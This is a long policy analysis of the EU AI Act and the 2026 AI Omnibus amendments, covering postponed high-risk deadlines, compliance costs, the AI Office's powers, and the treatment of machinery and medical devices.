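The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants the exemption for minor tasks in Article 6(3) applied "clearly and narrowly" so that it does not become a loophole. A narrow exemption would bring more systems under the high-risk rules. It could still help firms that are unsure whether the rules apply to them, because a start-up that knows its tool is high-risk can estimate the cost of complying.

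Even a good final text will leave much open, because the guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on how responsibilities pass between suppliers and customers.

### A form for the fundamental rights impact assessment

Deployers that must assess the effects on fundamental rights have also been waiting for the AI Office's template. The European Commission released a draft on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office wrote it with input from FRA, as a questionnaire that follows the six parts of the assessment listed in Article 27. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to offer as a fillable online tool.

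A draft explanatory notice comes with it and covers which deployers must make an assessment, when they must make it and how their work relates to the provider's. The notice is therefore the natural place to settle whether a private hospital must assess the software it uses to recruit cleaners, which the wording of Article 27 leaves open.

ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked for public consultation and for guidance to accompany the template, and the Commission is now providing both. The network also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. Article 27 doesn't require this, so a template could encourage it but could hardly impose it. For a small town, hiring an expert might well cost more than filling in the form.

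The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. It wants a mix of sectors, countries and sizes of organisation. Figures such as the 60 hours assumed earlier for a bank are still guesses, but the test could produce one of the first measurements of how long a high-risk duty takes if the AI Office records the time spent.

### What online compliance checkers can tell a firm

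A firm that does not want to pay a lawyer can use a free online tool to check its compliance with the AI Act. The most popular one, run by a non-profit organisation, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They also tested the eight that use questionnaires on six AI systems, including a spam filter and a program that screens CVs, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

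The checkers covered risk levels much better than the obligations that follow from them. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on which systems are high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the main technical requirements, such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Five covered the deployer's duties, and three covered the fundamental rights impact assessment.

The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in the mostly scientific texts that the researchers used for comparison. In the reports from the Commission's own checker, the figure was 83%. The researchers also found that 168 of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should" gave no instruction a user could carry out. Most of those 168 stated a legal duty without explaining how to fulfil it.

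Some of the 12 tools gave wrong answers. One questionnaire treated every system for real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns police use in public places. A firm that believed this answer might give up a lawful product. A chatbot classified the same system as banned when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o but as high-risk on the newer GPT-5, so some of these mistakes may disappear as models improve. None of the tools checked whether the user's own answers made sense.

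Counting cautious words is a crude method, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, because a careful answer about an unclear law has to be cautious. The researchers also chose mostly textbook cases and did not try to establish the legally correct answer for every report. The checkers would probably do worse on borderline systems. A maker of CV-screening software can use them to confirm that its product is high-risk, but Annex III already lists such software. They offer little to a firm that is unsure how its system should be classified.

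### How much of the burden comes from not knowing

In the AI Omnibus, the European Union acknowledged that late standards and national frameworks had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The passage gives no figure, and the EU had an incentive to stress the burden because it needed to justify a postponement.

As a rough illustration of the scale for providers, suppose 100 firms have one AI system each, and meeting the provider's duties costs €100,000 per system. In appliedAI's 2023 sample, which was classified under the draft law, 18% of systems were clearly high-risk and 40% were doubtful. If the same shares apply to these firms, and ten of the 40 doubtful systems are in fact high-risk, 28 firms would comply if every firm knew its system's status, at a total cost of €2.8 million.

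The table adds the cost of uncertainty about the doubtful cases under two assumptions. In the first, a lawyer settles each case correctly for €10,000. In the second, all 40 firms comply to be safe. Both columns assume that firms have to redo 30% of their work when the standards arrive.

| Cost for 100 firms | A lawyer settles the doubtful cases | All doubtful firms comply |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for the 28 high-risk systems | €2.8 million | €2.8 million |
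| Legal advice | €0.4 million | none |
| Needless compliance for 30 other systems | none | €3.0 million |
| Work redone after the standards arrive | €0.8 million | €1.7 million |
| **Total** | **€4.0 million** | **€7.5 million** |
| **Share due to not knowing** | **31%** | **63%** |

If firms had to redo only a tenth of their work, the shares would be 20% and 56%. The result depends mostly on whether legal advice can settle the doubt, and without final guidelines a lawyer can often give only a probability. The table also leaves out firms that drop a doubtful product and so have no compliance costs, though their customers lose the tool.

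Providers could avoid some of this cost by waiting for the standards, because they would then have less to redo. The postponement to December 2027 makes waiting safer. Even perfect guidance would not eliminate the €2.8 million cost of the duties themselves, but good standards might reduce it by sparing each firm from inventing its own tests.

Most of the burden on deployers comes from the duties themselves. The 400-employee manufacturer in the earlier example spends 154 hours on the AI Act in its first year. Better guidance might halve the 58 hours spent checking the provider's documents, writing an oversight procedure and training staff, which would cut the total by 19%. The 84 hours spent every year on checking rankings, reviewing the tool and explaining decisions to applicants would hardly change.

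## November 2025 to July 2026: how the law was amended

Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed the postponement it had refused in July 2025. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), its proposal of 19 November, combined a later start for the high-risk duties with smaller relief measures. Parliament and the Council accepted the later start but set a fixed date for it, and kept several duties the Commission had wanted to abolish. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

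### Eight months to move a deadline

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, although the civil society groups that opposed reopening the Act had asked for one. It described the amendments as technical and wrote that no policy options "could meaningfully be tested and compared". The second claim is hard to accept, because Parliament and the Council later chose a different way of setting the start date. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament's internal market committee, Skiotytė separated administrative simplification from more substantive changes to safeguards in the Commission's wider package of digital proposals. The AI proposal contained both. Shortening a form is simplification, but delaying the duties by 16 months affects how well the law protects people.

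The EU's data protection authorities delivered a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 18 March, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March. The Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that negotiations began the same day and that the last session was planned for 28 April. A dispute over the products in Annex I then held up the deal, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Parliament and the Council did not agree until 7 May.

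On 16 June the European Parliament replaced its March amendments with the agreed text (European Parliament, 2026). The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council approved the text on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

Until then, the legal deadline was still August 2026. Suppose a provider expected to redo €30,000 of work if it prepared without the standards, and to lose €300,000 in sales if it wasn't ready when the duties began. It should have kept preparing if it thought the chance of the amendment failing or coming too late was more than one in ten. Because the deal was slipping into May, it was reasonable to worry about this. Some cautious providers therefore probably spent money that an earlier decision would have saved them.

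### A fixed date instead of a condition

The Commission had proposed to make the start date depend on when standards or other support, such as common specifications and its own guidelines, were ready. Once it decided that enough support was available, the duties would have applied after a transition period. Even without that decision, they would have applied by a final date, which for Annex III systems was 16 months after the original one.

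*European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), a news report from the Society for Computers and Law, warned that the uncertain timing could make things more complex. For example, if the Commission had declared the support ready in March 2027 and allowed six months, the duties would have started in September, but without such a decision they would have started in December. A supplier planning a product launch in 2026 could not have known which date would apply.

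The signed amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), removed the condition. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and Annex I systems have until 2 August 2028, 12 months later.

The fixed date is the better solution. It reduces public protection only slightly, since most of the standards were still unfinished in late 2026 and an early start was becoming unlikely. It also prevents companies on the standards committees from gaining time by working slowly.

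But the duties will start even if the standards are still missing. A recital says that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time, but sets no consequence if it is not. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, only three months before many providers will need it. If the other documents are late too, companies will have a good argument for a second postponement, and some may already be counting on one.

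Businesses and public authorities mostly wanted more time, but consumer groups, some standards bodies and members of the public had objected that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. When the Commission asked small and medium-sized firms about their difficulties with the Act, the most common answer, from 30%, was uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied, while 18% named access to standards, guidance and other tools. A later date gives these firms more time to find out whether the rules apply to them, but does not make the Act's scope clearer.

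The Commission's proposal says that the delay should not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, but the accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (European Commission, 2025) accepts that a later start could delay the benefits. It calls the delay proportionate, because applying the rules without support might be impossible or extremely expensive. The staff document is more convincing, since a duty that starts in December 2027 will not protect a job applicant whom a biased tool rejects earlier that year.

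### Duties that the lawmakers kept

On AI literacy, registration and sensitive data, Parliament and the Council moved back towards the original law. They also added the ban on "nudifier" apps, which the Commission had not proposed. The civil society groups had feared that "targeted changes" would grow into larger cuts once lawmakers reopened the Act, but that did not happen to the measures in this table.

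| Measure | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | When support is ready, with a final date | Fixed dates |
| Staff's AI literacy | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Firms must still take measures to support it |
| Registration of exempted systems | Abolish | Keep, with two fewer entries |
| Sensitive data for bias testing | Allow more widely, where necessary | Allow more widely, where strictly necessary |
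| Small mid-caps | Extend several reliefs to them | Extended |
| AI Office's enforcement powers | The Commission specifies them later | Written into the Act |

Since February 2025, the Act had required every provider and deployer of AI to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among its staff, whatever the system's risk. Companies complained that it was unclear what level was sufficient. In a Commission survey of firms that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early, 54% reported extra costs because of this uncertainty, although they were already training staff.

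The Commission wanted to remove firms' AI literacy duty altogether. The final law still requires firms to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A firm whose employees use a chatbot for translations could probably comply with a short course and written advice. The separate duty to have competent, trained people oversee high-risk systems is unchanged, so the manufacturer in the earlier example would still need to spend 42 hours on an oversight procedure and training.

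The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they exempt under Article 6(3), such as a tool that only converts CVs into a common format. Companies had called registration an administrative burden. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

The amendments removed two entries from the registration form: the provider's short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the list of member states where it is available. Buyers can still look up which of the four exemptions a provider relies on, but not the reasoning. Leaving out the summary might save a provider half an hour, but it would have been useful to buyers, who have no right to see the provider's full assessment.

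The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test for bias. The Commission proposed extending this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. Businesses wanted the test for using such data loosened from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and the Commission's draft recital used the looser wording. The final law extends the permission but keeps the "strictly necessary" test. It also limits the extended permission to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

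Before an employer uses sensitive data to check whether its ranking tool marks down applicants from ethnic minorities, it must establish that synthetic, anonymised or other data would not be enough. It must then pseudonymise the sensitive data, control and document access to it, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

The strictest condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. The employer can tell the provider that the tool ranks one group too low, but cannot share the records that would help find the cause. Few small employers have anyone who can run such a test alone, so the permission will probably help large deployers and providers most.

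### Reliefs for small mid-caps

The Commission argued that firms that outgrow the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise suddenly lose the privileges that come with it, though they face similar administrative burdens. The lawmakers agreed, and small mid-caps now have a simplified documentation form and a lower maximum fine, and can expect authorities to consider their size when assessing their quality management systems.

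The AI Omnibus also introduces a relief that may be worth more. It lets all small and medium-sized enterprises, but not small mid-caps, meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. The original Act allowed this only for microenterprises, the very smallest firms. Firms with "partner" or "linked" enterprises are excluded, so a start-up could lose the relief if a larger company owns a quarter of its shares, although there are exceptions for some investors. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts these firms may simplify.

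The Commission estimates that about 7,000 additional firms could use the simplified version, but it does not estimate how much they would save. If each saved a tenth of the €62,400 annual cost of keeping a quality management system up to date in the 2021 study, the total would be about €44 million a year. This is only an illustration, and it probably overstates the savings because the €62,400 comes from medical devices.

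None of this reduces the work of a firm that only uses a high-risk system, such as the manufacturer in the earlier example.

### The AI Office's new powers

The AI Act leaves most supervision to national authorities, and many governments told the Commission that they lacked the money and the experts. The Commission therefore proposed to make its AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Parliament and the Council accepted this and extended it to systems built on a model from another company in the same group.

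They left some systems to national authorities, including those in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that banks or police forces provide. They also set out the AI Office's powers in the Act itself, whereas the Commission had wanted to specify them later. The office can inspect business premises, demand access to a system, accept binding commitments and impose fines. If a company does not cooperate, the office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. When a national authority asks the office to act, the office must say within four months whether it will.

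If a large model developer sells its own recruitment assistant, the AI Office supervises it as a provider. If a start-up builds a similar assistant on that developer's model, a national authority supervises the start-up. An employer that buys either assistant answers to its national authority. This arrangement could save large developers from dealing with up to 27 authorities, but it does little for small suppliers that build on other companies' models. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox with priority access for small firms, but only for the systems it supervises, and few small firms train their own general-purpose models.

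It is unclear how closely the office can supervise these systems. The Commission expected it to oversee at least 230 of them, plus up to 100 within online platforms and hundreds of smaller ones. The Commission planned 50 enforcement staff, or one for every six or seven of the 330 main systems.

### What the savings estimate counts

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. The table shows how its staff calculated this range.

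| Measure | Estimated yearly saving | Who would save |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | All firms using AI |
| Later start for the high-risk duties | €68–204 million | Providers |
| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | Providers |
| No registration of exempted systems | €0.15 million | Providers |
| Supervision by the AI Office | €3.7 million | National authorities |

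The largest item is a saving on AI literacy, which is separate from the high-risk duties. The staff assumed a saving of €1,000 a year for each of the 222,750 enterprises that, according to the EU's statistics office, had at least ten employees and used AI. The €1,000 is a guess. In the survey, 36% of respondents put their extra cost at up to €10,000 and others put it higher, but the staff reduced the average because large companies were overrepresented. Firms still have a literacy duty under the final law, so part of this saving will not occur. Without the literacy item, the total would be only €74 million to €210 million.

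The estimate for the later start assumes that complying without standards would cost providers 34% more. The staff multiplied this percentage by their 2021 estimate of providers' costs, which was €200 million to €600 million a year including outside assessment. The 34% comes from the same survey, which had 44respondents. The percentages given for this question are possible only if 15 or 30 of them answered it.

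Of the respondents, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and 40% gave no figure. The result is 34% if one uses 80% for the top group, the midpoints of the other two ranges, and zero for every missing answer. Leaving out the missing answers would give 57% and a saving of €113 million to €340 million. The answers may be too high, because companies that wanted a delay had a reason to stress the cost of not getting one.

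Presenting this as a recurring saving is also misleading, because the extra cost would disappear once the standards were ready, even without a postponement. However, the staff did not count the ordinary cost of the duties, which providers also avoid or defer during the delay. By the Commission's figures, that is another €200 million to €600 million for a full year.

The figure for small mid-caps appears to contain a mistake. The staff started with 38,000 such firms and said that 41% of large companies used AI, that a third of those users also developed it, and that a tenth of those developers would be affected. That gives about 520 firms, but the staff used 1,250, which is roughly the result without the 41% step. At €2,000 per firm, the saving would be about €1 million instead of €2.5 million.

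Eunews (2025) reported a saving of at least €225 million a year from simpler technical documentation for smaller firms. The staff document attributes only €2.5 million to that measure. Adding the €222.75 million for AI literacy gives €225.25 million, so Eunews probably attributed the combined saving to the documentation measure alone.

Almost all of the estimated savings for deployers come from the AI literacy measure, which the lawmakers cut back. The rest of the business savings goes to providers. The Commission did not include any savings from work that deployers of high-risk systems can postpone, although the earlier examples suggest that this work would cost a manufacturer €7,700 and a bank €12,000 in the first year. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to whether the AI Omnibus will lead more organisations to buy high-risk AI.

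### Systems launched before the start date

Deployers could save more from the exemption in Article 111 for systems that reach the market before the start date and do not change significantly afterwards. One sale before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model, so a provider that sells a ranking tool to its first customer in November 2027 can sell it to its thousandth in 2029 without a conformity assessment.

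Most customers therefore do not have to buy early. In January 2028, the 400-employee manufacturer could still choose the tool from November and avoid the deployer's duties. An organisation that builds its own system or orders a unique one has more reason to hurry, because it has no earlier unit to rely on and has to have the system in service before the start date.

The manufacturer would save much more time by choosing the older tool. On the earlier figures, a tool launched in January 2028 saves it 86 hours a year from the second year, after subtracting 84 hours of recurring work under the AI Act. An identical tool launched two months earlier would save it 170 hours a year. Even if the newer tool meant recruiters no longer had to read any applications, it would save only 136 hours a year.

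The real difference is probably smaller, since a careful employer would keep checking the rankings to avoid breaking discrimination law. Some buyers may also prefer a tool that has passed a conformity assessment. But a buyer that considers only staff time has a strong reason to choose the exempted product, and its applicants would then lose the explanations and checks the Act would have given them.

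Freezing a design is most attractive to small suppliers whose customers do not expect frequent improvements. If freezing saved the same €62,400 a year, a supplier with annual sales of €500,000 would gain only if it lost less than about an eighth of those sales because its software was ageing. For a supplier with €5 million in sales, the limit would be about one eightieth.

Suppliers may not be able to leave a tool unchanged if it runs on another company's language model. If the model's developer withdraws it, the supplier has to switch to a newer one, which could well count as a significant change. Keeping an old model also puts a supplier at a disadvantage, because the technology improves every few months. Many suppliers will probably lose the exemption within a few years by keeping up with competitors.

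The meaning of "significant change" is still unclear. A recital in the original Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether the provider foresaw the change in its conformity assessment. Systems from before the start date usually won't have had such an assessment, so there may be no document to compare the change with. A provider that wants to use the exemption should record the system's design and any updates it already plans before that date.

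The exemption also gives established suppliers an advantage. A start-up that enters the market in 2028 must bear costs that an older competitor can avoid until it redesigns its system. The AI Omnibus increased this advantage by delaying the cut-off date, so every Annex III system launched in the additional 16 months can now qualify.

The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030. Lawmakers kept this date when they postponed the others, so the gap between the start of the Annex III duties and this deadline shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

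Suppose a city signs a five-year contract in October 2027 for software that assesses housing benefit claims. The high-risk duties would not apply until August 2030, 34 months into the contract, but both the city and the provider would have to comply for the remaining 26 months. If the provider decides that updating the software is not worth the cost, the city may have to replace it before the contract ends. The city should require the provider to make the software compliant by August 2030, or at least agree who pays if it does not. A private lender with equally old software has no such deadline, so its borrowers could wait much longer for the same protection.

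### What the delay gave banks

The new date for credit scoring gives banks 16 more months, two thirds of the delay that BNP Paribas and the other signatories of the chief executives' letter had asked for. The extra time matters more to banks that develop their own scoring systems, because they have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. It matters little to banks that buy their systems, since the deployer's duties cost them little.

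A bank that puts its credit-scoring model into service before 2 December 2027 can avoid the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change to the model's design. But lenders have to update their models as borrowers' circumstances and the economy change. Adjusting the weight given to income may not count as a significant change, but adding a new source of data, such as customers' card payments, is more likely to. A bank that avoids useful updates to keep the exemption could lose more from bad loans than it saves on compliance.

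The extra time may also settle whether some credit-scoring models count as AI. Many lenders use statistical formulas much older than modern machine learning. The Commission's staff wrote in November 2025 that the AI Office was planning a workshop with independent experts to examine whether banks' systems for assessing creditworthiness meet the Act's definition of AI. If the simpler ones do not, banks could keep using them without the high-risk duties. That would lower lenders' compliance costs, but it would also give them a reason to keep an old formula when a newer AI model might judge borrowers better.

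## 2025 and 2026: machinery, medical devices and the problem of double rules

Makers of Annex I systems already had to prove under another EU law that their products were safe, and many wanted that law alone to cover the AI inside. The AI Omnibus instead gave them 12 more months to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. Software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, is a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and a notified body has to check it before it goes on sale. Because it needs that check, it is also high-risk under the AI Act, so its maker has to satisfy both laws. In July 2026 lawmakers ended this double requirement for machinery but kept it for medical devices. They are still considering a separate proposal to end it for medical devices.

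### Two sections of one annex

Annex I to the AI Act has two sections. Section A now lists 11 product laws, including those on toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. High-risk AI in these products has to meet the AI Act's requirements directly, in addition to those of the product law. Section B lists nine laws, including those on aircraft, trains, road vehicles and, since July 2026, machinery. AI in these products can also be high-risk, but the classification has few direct consequences. Under Article 2(2), as amended in 2026, the only parts of the Act that apply are the classification rule, some provisions on real-world testing and a few closing articles, most of which amend other laws.

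The AI Act's safeguards therefore apply to a Section B product only when the EU writes them into the law for that product. For aircraft, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements "into account" when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. It has no deadline for adopting these rules and can adapt the requirements to aviation.

These technical requirements concern what the manufacturer builds. The duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, such as keeping logs and putting competent people in charge, are in a different part of the Act, which the Commission does not have to take into account. So a company that buys a Section B product has no deployer's duties under the Act. Read literally, Article 2(2) even removes the duty to support staff's AI literacy for such a system.

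### The dispute over industrial AI

Parts of the machinery industry lobbied persistently for simpler compliance rules, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). Ståhl and Romani write for the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposed taking machinery out of Section A. The Commission's AI proposal of November 2025 left Sections A and B unchanged, but Parliament's position of March 2026 would have abolished Section A and moved medical devices to Section B.

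Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the negotiations broke down in late April over industrial AI that sector laws already cover. Under the compromise reached in May, only machinery moved to Section B. For products that stay in Section A, the Commission must switch off the AI Act duties that the product's own law already covers by 2 August 2027. It must do so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it issues itself unless Parliament or the Council objects.

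The consumer organisation BEUC criticised the machinery exemption, and Köver describes the new power as a back door for further deregulation without a new law. The Commission can use the power only where the product law protects people at least as well as the duty it replaces, and Parliament and the Council have three months, extendable to six, to object. Köver's criticism is still partly fair, because the Commission itself will judge which protections are equivalent. The power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which bind providers and others in the supply chain. Deployers' duties are in Article 26, so a hospital will keep its duties even if the maker of its software is exempted from some of its own.

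There may also be less duplication to remove than the phrase "double rules" implies. The AI Omnibus states in one recital that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", but in another that the AI and machinery rules "might lead to overlaps". Manufacturers of products covered by Section A can already build the AI requirements into their existing risk and quality management. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules.

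### What counts as a safety component

AI that is one part of a product can be high-risk only if it is a safety component. A component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The AI Omnibus narrowed only the first test, under which the safety function must now be the component's purpose as the provider defines it. The second test still applies whatever the component's purpose.

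This limits how far a manufacturer can escape the rules by describing its product differently. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault could lead to a fire or a release of carbon monoxide. AI that only plans when to heat the house is not a safety component, because a fault would only make the house cold or the bill higher. A system that aims a crop sprayer to save chemicals could be a safety component, since it might spray someone nearby.

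The draft guidelines interpret the old definition in almost the same words that lawmakers then added to the Act, so the amendment probably changes few classifications. It mainly gives makers of convenience features more certainty. Their customers get AI without the logs or instructions on human oversight that the Act requires for high-risk systems, which is reasonable if a fault cannot hurt anyone.

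### A forklift that fails to brake

Ståhl and Romani describe a warehouse worker who drives a forklift with AI-controlled emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise the person, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure.

They warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking. The present definition clearly includes this brake, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The maker probably could not avoid the definition by calling the brake "driver assistance". The brake can endanger people by failing to detect someone, or by stopping the truck abruptly while it carries a raised load after a false alarm.

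The brake is high-risk only if machinery law also requires an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation, which will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, requires one for safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a model that the maker trains once and then freezes. The table compares the rules for a new forklift under the two sections, assuming that such a model is included and using the postponed start date for both.

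| Question | If machinery had stayed in Section A | Now that it is in Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Must the maker meet the AI Act's standards for data, accuracy, logging and human oversight? | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | Yes, once the Commission adds them to the Machinery Regulation |
| Must the maker monitor the brake after sale and report serious incidents? | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | Yes, once the Commission adds these duties |
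| Must the warehouse monitor the brake, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it? | Yes | Not under the AI Act |
| Must the warehouse inform workers before it uses the brake? | Yes | Not under the AI Act |
| What happens if the Commission is late? | The duties start anyway | The maker's new AI duties do not start |

Machinery has a firmer guarantee than aircraft because the Commission must add the AI requirements through a delegated act that applies by 2 August 2028, when the duties start for other Annex I systems. Ståhl and Romani fear a gap in safeguards until then. But after the postponement, forklift makers would not have had these duties before that date even under Section A.

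The greater danger is that the Commission misses the deadline, as it did with its guidelines on classification. Even if it meets the deadline, manufacturers could have little time to prepare, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this to four. An act adopted in April 2028 might therefore become final only weeks before it applies. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's harmonised standards, if these are ready, but nobody can require them to.

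The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year, so Ståhl and Romani also somewhat overstate the case when they write that it has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. But the data is meant to show authorities that the machine complies, so it may not help a driver or safety representative who wants to know why the brake failed. In Section A, the employer would have had to keep any logs under its control for at least six months and could have looked up the failure.

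The move to Section B matters most after a near miss. Without it, a warehouse with reason to think that the brake endangered people would have had to stop using it and alert the maker or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including a duty on the maker to report serious incidents, but a near miss in which nobody is hurt does not count as a serious incident. The maker must also monitor its products after sale and may learn of the failure that way. If the maker doesn't learn of it, other warehouses with the same forklift may not hear about the failure until someone is injured.

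Workplace safety law still requires the employer to assess the danger, train its drivers and act on what it learns. It protects workers in that warehouse better than workers elsewhere. The forklift maker gets one main rulebook, and the warehouse has less paperwork, though probably only slightly less, because the employer has to train its drivers anyway.

### AI that reads X-rays in a hospital

Software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, for example, will have to meet both sets of requirements from August 2028, because medical devices are still in Section A.

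| Subject | Medical device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and works | Stated accuracy, and robustness against errors and attacks |
| Data | Evidence suited to the intended patients | Quality rules for training and test data, including checks for bias |
| Records | Technical documentation | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
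| After sale | Monitoring, and reports of harm to patients | Monitoring of AI-specific risks, and reports of breaches of fundamental rights |
| The hospital | Few duties at EU level | Competent oversight, monitoring, keeping logs, informing staff |

Manufacturers argue that device law should cover all of this. Olbrechts, a director of the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that detects cancer in tissue samples in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (2026). Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and manage safety throughout the product's life. Olbrechts says a separate assessment of the AI would repeat this "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

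The people who judge a device's clinical evidence are indeed best placed to judge its AI as well, but the AI Act does not require a separate assessment. It uses the procedure in device law and leaves the reporting of patient injuries to that law too. The additional work is mainly the items in the table's right-hand column, several of which are meaningful checks.

Health law researchers make the opposite case in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), published by the non-profit Health Action International. They argue that device law focuses on safety and performance and does not fully deal with biased training data or unequal results between groups of patients. They also point out that it puts no comparable duties on hospitals, although many risks arise only when doctors use the software.

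In an invented example, the hospital takes 20,000 X-rays a year, each of a different patient, and 200 show a tumour. The software finds 90% of the tumours overall, but only 75% in a group that makes up a fifth of the patients and was rare in the training data. It misses 10 of that group's 40 tumours. At the average rate, it would miss four. Radiologists may catch some of the six additional misses, but an evaluation based only on the average would not reveal the problem. The AI Act requires the maker to check its data for such bias and the hospital to monitor how the software performs.

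The hospital's own duties need not take much staff time. If ten radiologists each train for three hours and the department rechecks 400 X-rays a year at five minutes each, that takes about 63 hours in the first year. Software that saves one minute per X-ray would free about 333 hours over 20,000 X-rays. These duties are unlikely to deter a large hospital from buying the software, though a small clinic with few scans would gain much less.

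The direct loss to patients would be smaller. The AI Act's right to an explanation and its rule that deployers must inform the people affected apply only to Annex III systems. That list includes software that decides which emergency patients to treat first, but not software that only reads X-rays. A patient whose tumour such software misses therefore has neither right under the AI Act, even while medical devices remain in Section A.

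### The queue for notified bodies

Manufacturers and doctors complain about costs and delays that predate the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) supports strict device rules but says certification is too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and devices that hospitals develop themselves. It wants notified bodies to have more capacity. An evaluation of the device rules also found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026).

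The AI Act could lengthen the queue, because notified bodies will need AI skills and a designation under the Act. Olbrechts acknowledges that not all of them have these skills today. Taking devices out of Section A would spare notified bodies the extra designation, but they would still need the skills if device law adopted the same requirements.

The AI Omnibus eases the problem a little by letting assessors apply once for designation under both laws where the product law provides for this. It also lets existing notified bodies for Section A products assess high-risk AI temporarily, under certain conditions. But this permission lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, ending in January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin. It therefore helps manufacturers that prepare early, but any that wait will need a fully designated assessor.

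A delay could easily cost a hospital more than the manufacturer's additional paperwork would. The 2021 estimates of the first-year cost for a company with 100 employees and an existing quality management system ranged from €9,000 to about €275,000. Divided among 50 hospitals, that is €180 to €5,500 each.

If certification took six months longer, the hospital with 20,000 X-rays would lose 167 hours of radiologists' time, worth about €13,300 at €80 an hour. Doctors could also find some tumours later. These figures support the manufacturers' complaint about delay, but they do not show that the AI Act would cause a six-month delay or that moving devices to Section B would prevent it.

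### The proposal to move medical devices

On 16 December 2025, four weeks after its proposal for the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also move these devices from Section A to Section B. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* called this a "disruptive shift" and warned that complying with both laws would delay market access.

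Two bills were therefore dealing with the same question. The AI Omnibus negotiators left medical devices in Section A, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, but that did not end the Commission's separate proposal. In June 2026, MedTech Europe (2026) repeated that it had wanted the AI requirements in device law from the start.

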